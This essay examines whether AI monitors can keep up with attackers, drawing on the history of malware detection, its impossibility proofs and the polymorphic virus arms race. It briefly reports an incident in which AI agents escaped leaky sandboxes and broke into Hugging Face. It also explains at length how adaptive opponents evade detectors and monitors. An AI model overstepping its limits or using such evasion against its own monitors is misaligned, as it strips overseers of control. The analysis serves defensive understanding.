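# Can defensive AI keep pace with offensive AI? The evidence from malware detection

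## The hope that AI can police AI, and how detectors are scored

Defensive AI means AI systems that find and stop harm from other AI systems or the people who use them. Some look for intrusions on a company's network or repair flaws in its software. Others, called monitors, watch the behavior of another AI system or its users. Many people in the AI industry expect to rely heavily on such systems to keep powerful AI safe, because AI already acts faster than human staff can check. But attackers have AI too, so this approach can only work if the defending systems keep up.

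A version of this contest has been going on in computer security for about forty years. Malware is software written to act against the interests of the person whose computer runs it. For most of its history, other programs have tried to catch it, and its writers have kept changing it to evade them. This is the longest public record of automated defenders facing opponents who adapt.

### The hope and the people who hold it

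Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, gave the bluntest version of this hope when TIME interviewed him on 26 January 2024. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was publishing its models for anyone to download, and the interviewer asked what would happen if attack turned out to be stronger than defence. LeCun preferred spreading the technology to keeping it secret, because progress would then be so fast that "the bad guys always trail behind". He added, "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." Asked about a person who builds a drive to dominate into an AI, he said that if an AI behaves badly, "either by bad design or deliberately", then "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as societies have police and armies.

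LeCun's argument depends on the good AIs being smarter than the bad ones. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could freely download AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police keep their legal monopoly. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the good AIs would stay ahead.

LeCun has not grown more worried since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents with rogue AI, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed them on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents. This argument for better containment is separate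 from his 2024 argument that AI can police AI, so one could be right even if the other is wrong.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more guarded. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he sorted technologies by whether they make it easier to attack other people or to defend against them, and urged the world to speed up the defensive ones. He called this programme d/acc, where "d" stands for "defensive" (or "decentralization", or "differential") and "acc" for "acceleration". The recent improvements in computer security that he listed, such as security chips in phones and browsers that keep applications away from the user's files, all make break-ins harder, but none is a detector. As a sign that defence can hold, he pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency that a successful hacker could steal anonymously, most of which has remained unstolen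 for over a decade.

Buterin did not expect any of this to happen by itself. His example was the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a largely sympathetic reading, pointed out that markets often undersupply safety and security, and that Buterin did not say what changes to markets would fix that. Buterin has since added measures beyond defence. ChainCatcher (2025), in *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"*, reported that he wanted legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide hardware-level "soft pause" that could cut global computing power by 90 to 99%.

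LeCun and Buterin said little about how AI would help defenders *more* than attackers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier proposed a mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018). He attributed attackers' long-standing advantage on the internet to the way people and computers divide the work. Computers are fast and never tire, so a single attack program can reach millions of machines almost at once. Defence relies heavily on people, who are good at reasoning and understanding context, to tell real attacks from false alarms, work out what is going on and respond. But people are slow and get bored by repetitive work, so an attack typically sets the strengths of computers against the weaknesses of people. If AI lets computers take over the reasoning as well, both sides gain, but defence gains more because its reliance on people was what held it back.

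The argument is good, but it depends on defence having had more human labour to replace, which the essay doesn't establish. Attackers also relied on people to find new kinds of flaws and to adapt when a defence changed, and Schneier's own list of things AI might take over includes that work. He expected many of his details to be wrong and warned of new asymmetries that nobody could foresee. Later, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, feared that AI would "tip the scales completely" toward attackers, while Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, was more hopeful, at least about newly written software.

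By the autumn of 2026, the hope that AI could police AI had become close to the industry's plan. In late August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories published an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening cyber defences, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. A month later, Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that executives and researchers called more AI the surest remedy for both hackers and rogue agents. They added that "AI will be needed to police AI" but that people would still have to set the priorities. O'Malley (2026) expressed the same idea in the title *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*.

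The break-in at Hugging Face was an early, awkward test of the idea that AI can police AI. The company wanted AI to help it assess the attack, but safeguards against misuse in the American models it tried hindered that work. Bomey and Sabin report that Hugging Face ended up using a Chinese model.

### Two targets, and what malware can test

LeCun's phrase "either by bad design or deliberately" combines two different problems, misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person directs an AI to do harm. That person is an outsider with a budget who can choose among tools and see whether an attack worked. In misalignment, the opponent is the AI itself, pursuing aims its makers did not intend. It may be running on the defender's own machines, with passwords the defender gave it, and it may be closely related to the AI that monitors it.

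Malware is a direct precedent for misuse, since people write it for their own ends. An AI company can monitor for misuse only while customers run the model on the company's computers, and Schneier, in his 2026 essay, expects such monitoring to become "increasingly irrelevant" as people run powerful models on their own machines. Detection would then have to happen at the victim's end, with no view of the attacker's preparations. Antivirus software has always had to work this way, so the precedent may be closer than it looks. Malware is only an analogy for misalignment, and that comparison needs more care.

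The malware record is worth studying because attackers and defenders both had strong reasons to win, and because outside laboratories and academics have published figures on how much malware the defenders' products catch. Most forecasts about AI defence lack comparable evidence.

Before reading such figures one has to decide what "keeping pace" would mean, because it can mean at least three things:

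- Detection at first contact: the share of new malware that a detector flags the first time it meets it.
- Delay until detection: the time from the release of a piece of malware until detectors flag it.
- Total damage: the harm that malware does in spite of all defences, in money, lost data or disrupted services.

Detection at first contact doesn't determine total damage. A detector might miss nearly every new program at first contact but catch each one within the hour, and if the malware spreads slowly, it does little harm. Damage can also rise while detection improves. If a detector goes from catching 99% of attempts to 99.5% while attackers go from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, the number that succeed rises from 10 to 50. Buterin's point about unstolen cryptocurrency concerns total damage, and it would hold even if every detector on the market were mediocre. But when a harm can't be undone,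 only detection at first contact counts, because even a short delay is too long.

### Scoring a detector

A detector examines an item, such as a file, an email or a chatbot session, and either flags it or lets it pass. It can miss a malicious item or flag a harmless one, so it needs two scores. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of malicious items that it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.

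Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A detector can catch all malware by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Many detectors score how suspicious each item is and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms, so a vendor's advertised detection rate is hard to judge without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

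The person who has to deal with the alerts wants to know something else again: how likely is it that this flagged item is really malicious? That is the detector's *precision*, the share of flagged items that are in fact malicious. It depends on the two rates and also on the *base rate*, the share of all examined items that are malicious. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate. Then

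precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all items that are both malicious and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all items flagged, rightly or wrongly.

When malware is rare, even a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 files are malicious, a base rate of 0.01%, the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless files, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, so the precision is about 1%. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert would need roughly 840 hours to find those 99 files. If the software deletes whatever it flags, it destroys about a hundred harmless files for every malicious one.

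The false alarm rate is what does this. With the detection rate fixed at 99%, the same million files give:

| False alarm rate | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | about 91% |

As a rule of thumb, when malicious items are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, half of the alerts are real when the false alarm rate equals the base rate. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since a rate of 100% would catch one more file and leave the precision in the top row at about 1%.

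The same arithmetic gives a reason to distrust some impressive results. If researchers test the detector from the top row on a collection in which half the files are malicious, its precision is 99%. Only the base rate has changed, so the figure is a poor guide to the detector's precision on a computer where almost every file is harmless. Plain accuracy, the share of all items that a detector judges correctly, is an even worse guide. On the million files above, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, which makes it more accurate than the detector that catches 99 of the 100 malicious files.

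Schneier thought defence was slow partly because humans had to tell real attacks from false alarms, and the table shows how large that job becomes when real attacks are rare. An AI that did this sorting well would help defenders a lot, but it would also be a detector with its own false alarm rate.

### Repeated tries

A detection rate describes a single attempt, and attackers can often make many. Suppose a detector catches each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one gives no information about the others. The detector then catches all n attempts with probability p^n, and at least one gets through with probability 1 − p^n. With p = 0.99 and 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. With a better detector, at p = 0.999, the chance over 100 attempts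 falls to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts again has a 63% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, so the chance that at least one gets through can be much higher or lower than 63%. Suppose a detector always catches 99 of every 100 kinds of malware and always misses the other one. Its detection rate, averaged over the kinds, is still 99%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and sends out 100 copies has a 1% chance of getting anything through, although in that case all 100 copies get through. If the attacker picks again at random for each attempt, the chance is 63%. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can test malware against it privately to find the kind it misses, then succeed on the first real attempt.

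Learning from failure has a similar effect, even if the attacker has no copy of the detector. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and each failure raises that chance by one percentage point, the attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the 12th attempt. If the chance stayed at 1%, that would take 69 attempts.

Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. Once an antivirus company catches a new piece of malware on one customer's computer, it can send a description to all the others, so the next attempts with the same program fail. A company that catches a customer misusing its AI can close the account. The makers of a misaligned AI may be in an even better position, since they can retrain it or switch it off after one clear detection. If they do so every time, the attacker's overall chance of success stays near the 1% of a single try. But defenders can respond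 only to failures they hear about, and they don't hear about them when attackers test privately against their own copy of the detector.

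## Proofs that no malware detector can be perfect

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can test malware against it in private and, in theory, build the detector into the malware. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) used this idea to prove that no program can correctly separate every virus from every harmless program. Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, had already written viruses. The first took him eight hours in November 1983. *Computer Viruses* (1987), the journal version of the work, reported five authorised trials on a Unix computer. In each trial, the virus gave him full control of the system in under an hour.

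Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. This definition is narrower than malware, but the proofs do not depend on that restriction.

### Cohen's contradiction

Suppose that someone has a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes and always gives the right verdict, "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen's argument then runs as follows:

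1. Write a program, P, that contains a copy of D.
2. When P starts, it runs D on P's own text.
3. If the verdict is "virus", P infects nothing.
4. If the verdict is "not a virus", P infects another program.

If D flags P, then P infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D clears P, then P infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. Step 2 is valid because a program can work with its own text, which is a standard result. The assumption that D exists must therefore be false.

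If a real detector avoids the contradiction by never finishing its analysis of P, then P waits forever and infects nothing, so the detector has failed to clear a harmless program.

Cohen applied the same argument to variants of a virus. Suppose a comparison program could always determine whether two programs do the same thing. Take two versions of a virus that each run this comparison on the pair. If the result is "same", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they do different things. If the result is "different", neither prints anything, so they do the same thing. The result is wrong in both cases, so no general method can always determine whether two versions of a virus are equivalent.

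### The halting problem

Cohen's proof relies on P, a contrived program that contains its own detector. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same result from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly for every program. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle it, because a program that is still running after a million steps may stop at the next one.

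Evans showed that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. For any program Q, we can build a longer program that runs Q and then infects a file. The longer program is a virus if Q stops, but it never reaches the infecting step if Q runs forever. By checking the longer program, a perfect detector could therefore determine whether any given Q stops, which Turing proved no program can do.

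Evans pointed out that this simple version fails if Q itself infects a file and then runs forever. The detector would rightly flag the longer program, but anyone relying on the verdict would wrongly conclude that Q stops. The fix is to redirect everything Q writes to temporary copies of the files, which the computer later deletes. Q still stops or runs forever as before, but it can't infect any real file, so the longer program is a virus only if Q stops.

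The same proof works if infection is replaced with deleting files or stealing passwords. More generally, Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can always decide whether other programs have a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, lists other tasks with the same limit, including detecting behaviour that occurs only when something triggers it.

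*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so anyone who tests the program by running it for a while will see nothing wrong. But certifying it as harmless forever would require proving the conjecture.

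*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applied the same reasoning to a superintelligent machine. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applied it to language-model agents that write and run programs. It proved that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether the agent will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one.

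### Watching a program instead of reading it

The argument so far covers static detection, which judges a program by its contents. Cohen argued that behavioural detection, which judges a program by what it does when it runs, has the same problem. A virus uses the same services of the computer as any other program, so the detector has to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself has put an altered copy of itself into another program, which makes it a virus by his definition. Whether it does so depends on the source code it receives. To know whether a run will be viral, the detector has to judge that source code by its contents, and Cohen had just proved that no detector can always do that correctly.

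Evans came to the opposite conclusion about behavioural detectors: "there is no theoretical reason they could not be perfect." Cohen's detector has to predict what a program will do, whereas Evans had in mind software that watches closely enough to interrupt a harmful act as it happens, which needs no prediction. Both conclusions fit Pérez-Acle's proof that, for a rule of the form "never perform this operation", watching a program catches every violation but cannot establish that the program will never commit one.

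This only helps if the harmful act is recognisable when it occurs. Evans admitted that the challenge is to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop it without also stopping useful programs. Cohen's compiler shows the difficulty, because a compiler is meant to change other programs. Even when the rule is exact, some violations are hard to catch by watching a program run. For example, a rule might require a program's published output to be the same whichever of two secrets it holds. To find a leak, an observer compares a run with one secret to a run with the other. If one run stops producing output, the observer can't tell whether the program has halted or is just slow. Pérez-Acle proved that no method can confirm every leak, or confirm compliance for every program that follows the rule.

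### One virus for all detectors

Cohen proved that for every detector there is some program P, either a virus or harmless, that it gets wrong. But P works against one particular detector, so the defender could hope to add a special rule for P once someone found it. Chess and White proved in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that such a fix cannot always work, because there is a single virus that no algorithm detects perfectly.

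*Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post by Juan Tapiador on the blog 3OHA, explains how Chess and White's virus, W, works. Chess and White counted a family of programs as one virus if each member eventually produces the others, so their definition covers viruses that change from copy to copy. Every copy of W has a fixed frame and a replaceable part. The copy runs the replaceable part on its own full code and exits if the result is "true". Otherwise it spreads, and puts a random program into the replaceable part of the next copy.

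Any program might end up in that slot, including any proposed detector for W. The copy that contains the detector behaves like Cohen's P. If the detector flags the copy, the copy exits, so it isn't a virus. If the detector clears the copy, the copy spreads as an instance of W.

The result also holds for a looser definition of detection, under which the detector may flag programs that carry other viruses and fails only if it misses a copy of W or flags a program with no virus. It still fails, because a program that only exits carries no virus of any kind.

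Chess and White wrote that the main practical effect of this result was to dispel the idea that a defender with a copy of a virus can always make a detector for it "that has no false positives". They were right not to claim more, because a scanner that is allowed false alarms can flag every program with W's frame, whatever is in the slot. It will miss no copies, and few people would mind losing the harmless programs it flags, since most of them do little except run a test and exit.

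### When detection is possible but slow

Antivirus software mostly looks for known viruses, which is much easier than recognising any virus at all, provided the known virus never changes. A standard search method can find a fixed pattern in a file in no more steps than the combined lengths of the file and the pattern. In 2003 Spinellis, a computer scientist at the Athens University of Economics and Business, proved that reliable identification becomes hard again if the virus mutates, because the problem is then *NP-complete*, even when the virus's length is limited.

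NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

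Spinellis worked from satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true for at least one setting of the variables. Checking one setting is easy, but N variables have 2^N settings, which is about a million for 20 variables and about 10^18 for 60.

The virus in Spinellis's proof carries a logical formula with N true-or-false variables, a counter and a marker. Each generation tries the setting of the variables that corresponds to the counter, turns the marker on if that setting makes the formula true, and adds one to the counter. After 2^N generations the virus has tried every setting. A program with the counter at its end and the marker on is therefore a descendant of the original virus if and only if some setting makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability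 problem, so a detector that was always right and always quick could be used to solve satisfiability quickly.

Spinellis then described an easy way around the difficulty. A scanner could flag every program that contains the virus's copying code and ignore the marker and the counter. Scanning time would grow only in proportion to the length of the file. The scanner would also flag some programs that could never descend from the original, but he thought users would probably tolerate this.

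He worried most that viruses would change so much that scanners would have only very short patterns left to look for. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern by chance. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so each would appear about four times if the data were random. A scanner looking for one of them would raise false alarms on ordinary music collections.

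### What a useful detector can give up

Evans summed up the theory by writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". The proofs rule out a detector that can take any program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A useful detector can fall short of that standard in several ways, each with its own drawback.

The most obvious way around the proofs is to accept some mistakes. The proofs contain no error rates, so they are compatible with a detector that is wrong about one program in a trillion and with one that is no better than a coin toss. Pérez-Acle measured errors on 2.2 million short random programs, 1.6% of which would at some point perform a forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and cleared it if nothing forbidden had happened by then. Among the longest programs, the test missed about 30% of the bad ones with 8 steps and 0.2% with 32.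 With 128 steps, it missed none, whatever the program's length.

Pérez-Acle also tried eight checkers on programs with a time limit. Each program was written to run the checker on itself and do the opposite of the verdict. The checker that simulated the program for the whole time limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

Tiny random programs are not much like real software, so the percentages don't apply to it. But the contrast matters because people write malware to get past detectors, so average performance on programs not designed to deceive is a poor guide to performance on malware. An attacker needs only a program that the detector misses, not a paradox like Cohen's.

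A checker can also refuse whatever it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle's example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. A list of approved software is simpler still. Such checkers err by rejecting harmless programs. For any checker that never certifies a bad program, Pérez-Acle showed how to construct a harmless one, not much longer than the checker, that it will never certify. Cohen had already warned that cautious rules tend to make a computer less and less usable for sharing, and that complete isolation was the only policy that could be proved safe. Franco and Gershenson show that the original problem returns if an approved list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs given to it as data, because the dangerous program can arrive as data.

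Another objection to the proofs is that real computers are finite, whereas Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without stopping, it must have repeated one and will never stop. In principle, then, simulation can determine whether a program on such a machine will stop. Evans considered a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, very little by modern standards. It has 2^131,072 configurations, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

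Asking what a program does within a time limit is more practical. If the limit is an hour, running the program in a sandbox for an hour gives the answer. A clever checker can sometimes get the answer much sooner by reading the program, but Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs. A checker that is quick on every program must therefore sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

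### Whoever moves second

After his proof, Cohen made a less often quoted claim that every virus can be detected by some scheme and every scheme can be evaded by some virus. The example virus in his 1984 text put a certain number at the start of each file it infected. A scanner could look for that number, but an attacker who knew about the scanner could choose a different one. Cohen wrote that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected", and that no detection mechanism is safe from infection. Chess and White's W does not contradict his claim, because it defeats only detectors that must avoid false alarms, and Cohen was willing to accept false alarms.

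Both halves of Cohen's claim favour whoever moves second and knows what the opponent has built. An attacker moves second against a detector already on people's computers, and an antivirus company moves second against a virus it has captured. The proofs don't show how long each reply takes, what it costs, or how much harm is done in the meantime.

Cohen expected viruses and defences to evolve together, with the eventual result "unclear in all but the simplest circumstances". He advised users to vary their defences, because if everyone had the same one, a single virus might defeat them all. He suggested watching for events that are rare in normal use and raising an alarm when they exceeded some threshold. An attacker who learned the threshold could keep a virus below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly. He thought this might let defenders limit the spread of a virus even without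 detecting it, while interfering little with legitimate work.

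## Signatures, polymorphic viruses and emulation

Cohen expected each side to beat whatever the other had already built, and the first decade of antivirus software went much like that. Nachenberg (1997), an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, described the exchange in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then the usual PC operating system, up from only a handful six years earlier.

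### Signatures and encrypted viruses

Early viruses put identical copies of themselves into other programs. A researcher given a new virus would pick out a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy and, as far as anyone knew, nowhere else. The scanner searched every program on the disk for every signature on its list and reported any match.

The main difficulty was speed, since the PCs of the time were slow to search hundreds of kilobytes for hundreds of signatures. But nearly all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected program, so a scanner could read less than 8 kilobytes of each program and still find the vast majority. Later scanners read even less. They followed any jumps from the program's first instruction and searched only where they led, because most viruses took control there.

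Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short routine that unscrambles it when the program starts. Most used a new key for each copy, so the body differed between copies. The decrypting routine had to stay unencrypted so that the processor could run it, and in these viruses it was the same in every copy. Researchers began taking their signatures from the routine instead.

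That worked, but the decryption routines were small, often with only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. Signatures that short can match harmless files by chance, a problem Spinellis later worried about, so companies added a second check. When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to decrypt the body and examine it. Most of the encryption was simple enough for this to succeed, and by 1997 Nachenberg considered encrypted viruses an easy problem.

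A *polymorphic virus* encrypts its body and carries a mutation engine, a component that writes a new decrypting routine for each infection. The routines all do the same job with different instructions, and the most complex engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of them. The first polymorphic virus, 1260, appeared around 1990. The trade magazine Virus Bulletin recalled in December 1992 that one specialist had responded by calling such a virus impossible.

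No fixed signature could cover all those routines, so companies wrote a separate detection program for each of the more complex polymorphic viruses. Writing each program took a trained researcher a lot of work, and running it slowed the scanner. The programs were also prone to false alarms because some of the routines looked much like ordinary software.

### The Mutation Engine

In January 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that other people could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, Dark Avenger posted it on public bulletin boards with instructions and a telephone number for technical support.

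Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, tested scanners on nearly 9,500 copies of a virus that used the engine. VIRUS-L Digest (1992), a mailing list on computer viruses, carried the results in June:

| Scanner | Copies missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 92.1% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 93.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 99.86% |
| SCAN 89-B | 4 | 99.96% |
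| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 99.99% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 100% |
| Digital Dispatch's special-purpose detector | 0 | 100% |

Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, put the worst misses in Bontchev's tests at about 10%.

A marketing bulletin for SCAN advertised its result as 99.95% effectiveness. Bontchev was annoyed and replied that SCAN had failed, as had every other scanner that missed even one copy. He argued that a detection rate of 90% was acceptable across many different viruses, but that a scanner that misses any copy of a particular virus doesn't detect that virus.

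A virus copies itself, so the number of copies that a scanner misses can grow with each round of cleaning. Suppose a computer has 1,000 infected programs and the scanner misses 10% of copies. The owner replaces the 900 flagged programs with clean backups. The virus in the other 100 then reinfects those 900, and the next scan misses 90 of the new copies, so 190 programs now carry copies that the scanner can't detect. After seven rounds more than half of the programs do, and after 22 rounds about 90%. Meanwhile the scanner reports fewer infections each time, so the cleaning appears to be working. Ször and Ferrie described the end point as a machine on which every program is infected and the scanner finds nothing.

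Even at SCAN's rate of 4 misses in about 9,500, a computer with 1,000 infected programs has about a one in three chance of holding at least one copy that SCAN would miss.

The first perfect scores in Bontchev's tests came about five months after the engine's release. *1992 Michelangelo*, a history supplied by the antivirus company Dr Solomon Software, says that the better companies quickly shipped a detector that caught 90 to 99% of copies, then followed it with a complete one. Alan Solomon, the company's founder, may have been too relaxed about the interval. In May 1992 he told The Christian Science Monitor that the engine was "not a threat" (*New Computer Viruses*, 1992). The version of FindVirus that missed 744 copies was his company's product and used detection files from that same month.

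Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. Virus Bulletin wrote in June 1993 that researchers had passed the engine around for several months without doing much about it, and that vendors made detection a priority only once Bontchev started publishing scores. Until then, customers couldn't tell that their scanners missed it.

A perfect score on 9,469 copies doesn't prove complete detection either. If the copies are a random sample of the engine's output, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the scanner misses fewer than about 1 in 3,000. Virus Bulletin's *MtE Detection* (1992) reports that Fridrik Skulason's scanner F-Prot later passed a test on more than a million copies. That lowers the limit to about 3 in a million, low enough that few users would ever meet a missed copy, although Skulason ran the test himself.

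Bontchev accepted that tests could only expose a failure. *Re* (Stolz, 1992), a reply to him on the same mailing list, suggested working out from the engine's code everything it could produce, then designing a detector that provably covers all of it. The developer of Digital Dispatch's detector had done something close to this, basing it on a full analysis of the engine. Cohen's impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because the detector has to handle the output of only one known engine.

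Far fewer viruses used the engine than people had feared. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, only a dozen or two ever did, because virus writers soon noticed that a scanner that caught one could easily catch the rest. These viruses all used Dark Avenger's engine, which gave defenders a common feature to look for.

Other engines followed, and some antivirus companies never caught up. In Virus Bulletin's 1994 *Comparative Review*, two scanners each detected more than 97% of the standard set of viruses but only 10 to 13% of the polymorphic viruses.

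### Generic decryption

In the mid-1990s several companies adopted a method that spared them from analysing each engine separately. Nachenberg called it *generic decryption*, and it is the clearest success in the defenders' record. It works as follows:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into a simulated computer, a piece of software that imitates a processor and its memory. Nothing the program does there can affect the real machine.
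2. The scanner runs the program from its first instruction. If the program carries a polymorphic virus, the decrypting routine normally starts almost at once and begins to unscramble the body.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of the simulated memory that the program has changed, looking for signatures of known virus bodies.
4. If it finds one, it reports the virus by name. If it finds none within some limit, it stops the simulation and passes the program.

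Emulation works because a polymorphic virus changes only its encryption and decrypting routine, while the body underneath stays the same in every copy. A processor can't run encrypted instructions, so the virus has to decrypt the body before it can infect anything. The scanner can therefore let the virus decrypt itself in the emulator, however strong the encryption is and however many decrypting routines the mutation engine can write.

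Generic decryption also makes false alarms rarer, because the scanner can compare the whole decrypted body with a known virus instead of relying on an odd-looking routine as a sign of infection. It is still a form of signature scanning, since the scanner runs the program to expose the decrypted code and then checks that code against known signatures.

Defenders now needed less time than virus writers. A virus writer often spent weeks or months on a good mutation engine, while a researcher with a captured copy could add detection within minutes or hours. The older method had taken days or months. The researcher still needed a captured copy because the scanner could recognise only bodies it had signatures for.

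Nachenberg's employer sold antivirus software, and his article gives no detection rates, so his claim that the polymorphic problem was "under control" calls for some caution. Ször and Ferrie agreed with him in 2001, but they worked for Symantec too. They wrote that most polymorphic viruses had become boring and that most products handled them fairly easily. They also wrote that some scanners hadn't survived the DOS polymorphic viruses at all, and that some products still missed copies of a Windows virus with only 96 different decrypting routines.

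### How long to keep watching

The hard part of generic decryption is deciding when to stop simulating a file. The scanner can stop when a virus signature appears, but nearly all files are harmless and never produce one. The low base rate of infection, which makes false alarms such a burden, also means that clean files take up almost all of the scanning time.

Nachenberg estimated that simulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses. At that rate, a disk with 1,000 programs would take about three and a half days. Stopping after the first 15 instructions would be very fast, but it would miss viruses whose decrypting routines contain enough do-nothing instructions. Nachenberg compared the choice to the halting problem, since the scanner has to decide whether a program that has done nothing suspicious so far ever will. Antivirus researchers had not agreed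 on a good rule for when to stop, and each product used its own.

A virus that idles before decrypting itself loses only a moment on each infected program, but a scanner that waits long enough to catch it has to wait just as long on every clean program. Ször and Ferrie described a virus from 2000 that could run millions of pointless steps before starting its real work.

The simulation can also differ from the victim's computer. Nachenberg gave the example of a virus that runs properly only on an older type of processor than the one the scanner simulates. Simulating all 20 or so types would have made the scanner too slow to use. Ször and Ferrie described viruses that replicate only on certain days, or only with a working internet connection. They pointed out that someone who tested a scanner on a Sunday could miss thousands of samples that replicate only from Monday to Friday.

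All of these exploit the same gap in generic decryption, which is that a virus has to reveal its body to do harm but doesn't have to do so during the scan. Nachenberg admitted that the method couldn't detect whole classes of polymorphic viruses, and that these might be no harder to write than the ones it caught. Companies went back to writing detection programs for them by hand, which is practical only while there are few such viruses.

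### Metamorphic viruses

A *metamorphic virus* rewrites its whole body with every copy, using different instructions to do the same things. It needs no encryption, so there is no decrypting routine to recognise and no hidden original. A snapshot of the computer's memory at the right moment would show the unchanging body of a polymorphic virus, but a complex metamorphic virus has no unchanging body for a scanner to match against its signatures, however long it waits.

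A virus can behave the same way even when its code changes. Ször and Ferrie showed this with ACG, a metamorphic virus for DOS. Its instructions varied from copy to copy, but within one class of ACG viruses a particular request to the operating system always carried the same values. A scanner could recognise the virus by running the program in a simulated computer and recording enough of these requests. Most products still missed ACG from time to time, even though Virus Bulletin regularly used it in tests.

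Detection like this took a lot of work for each virus. Ször and Ferrie wrote that to recognise a metamorphic virus perfectly, a scanner has to reconstruct the virus's essential instructions from whatever altered version it finds. Shortcuts, such as looking for odd changes in a file's layout, often raised too many false alarms. Adding detection for a single difficult virus could slow scanning by 5 to 15%. Ten such viruses at 10% each would at least double scan time.

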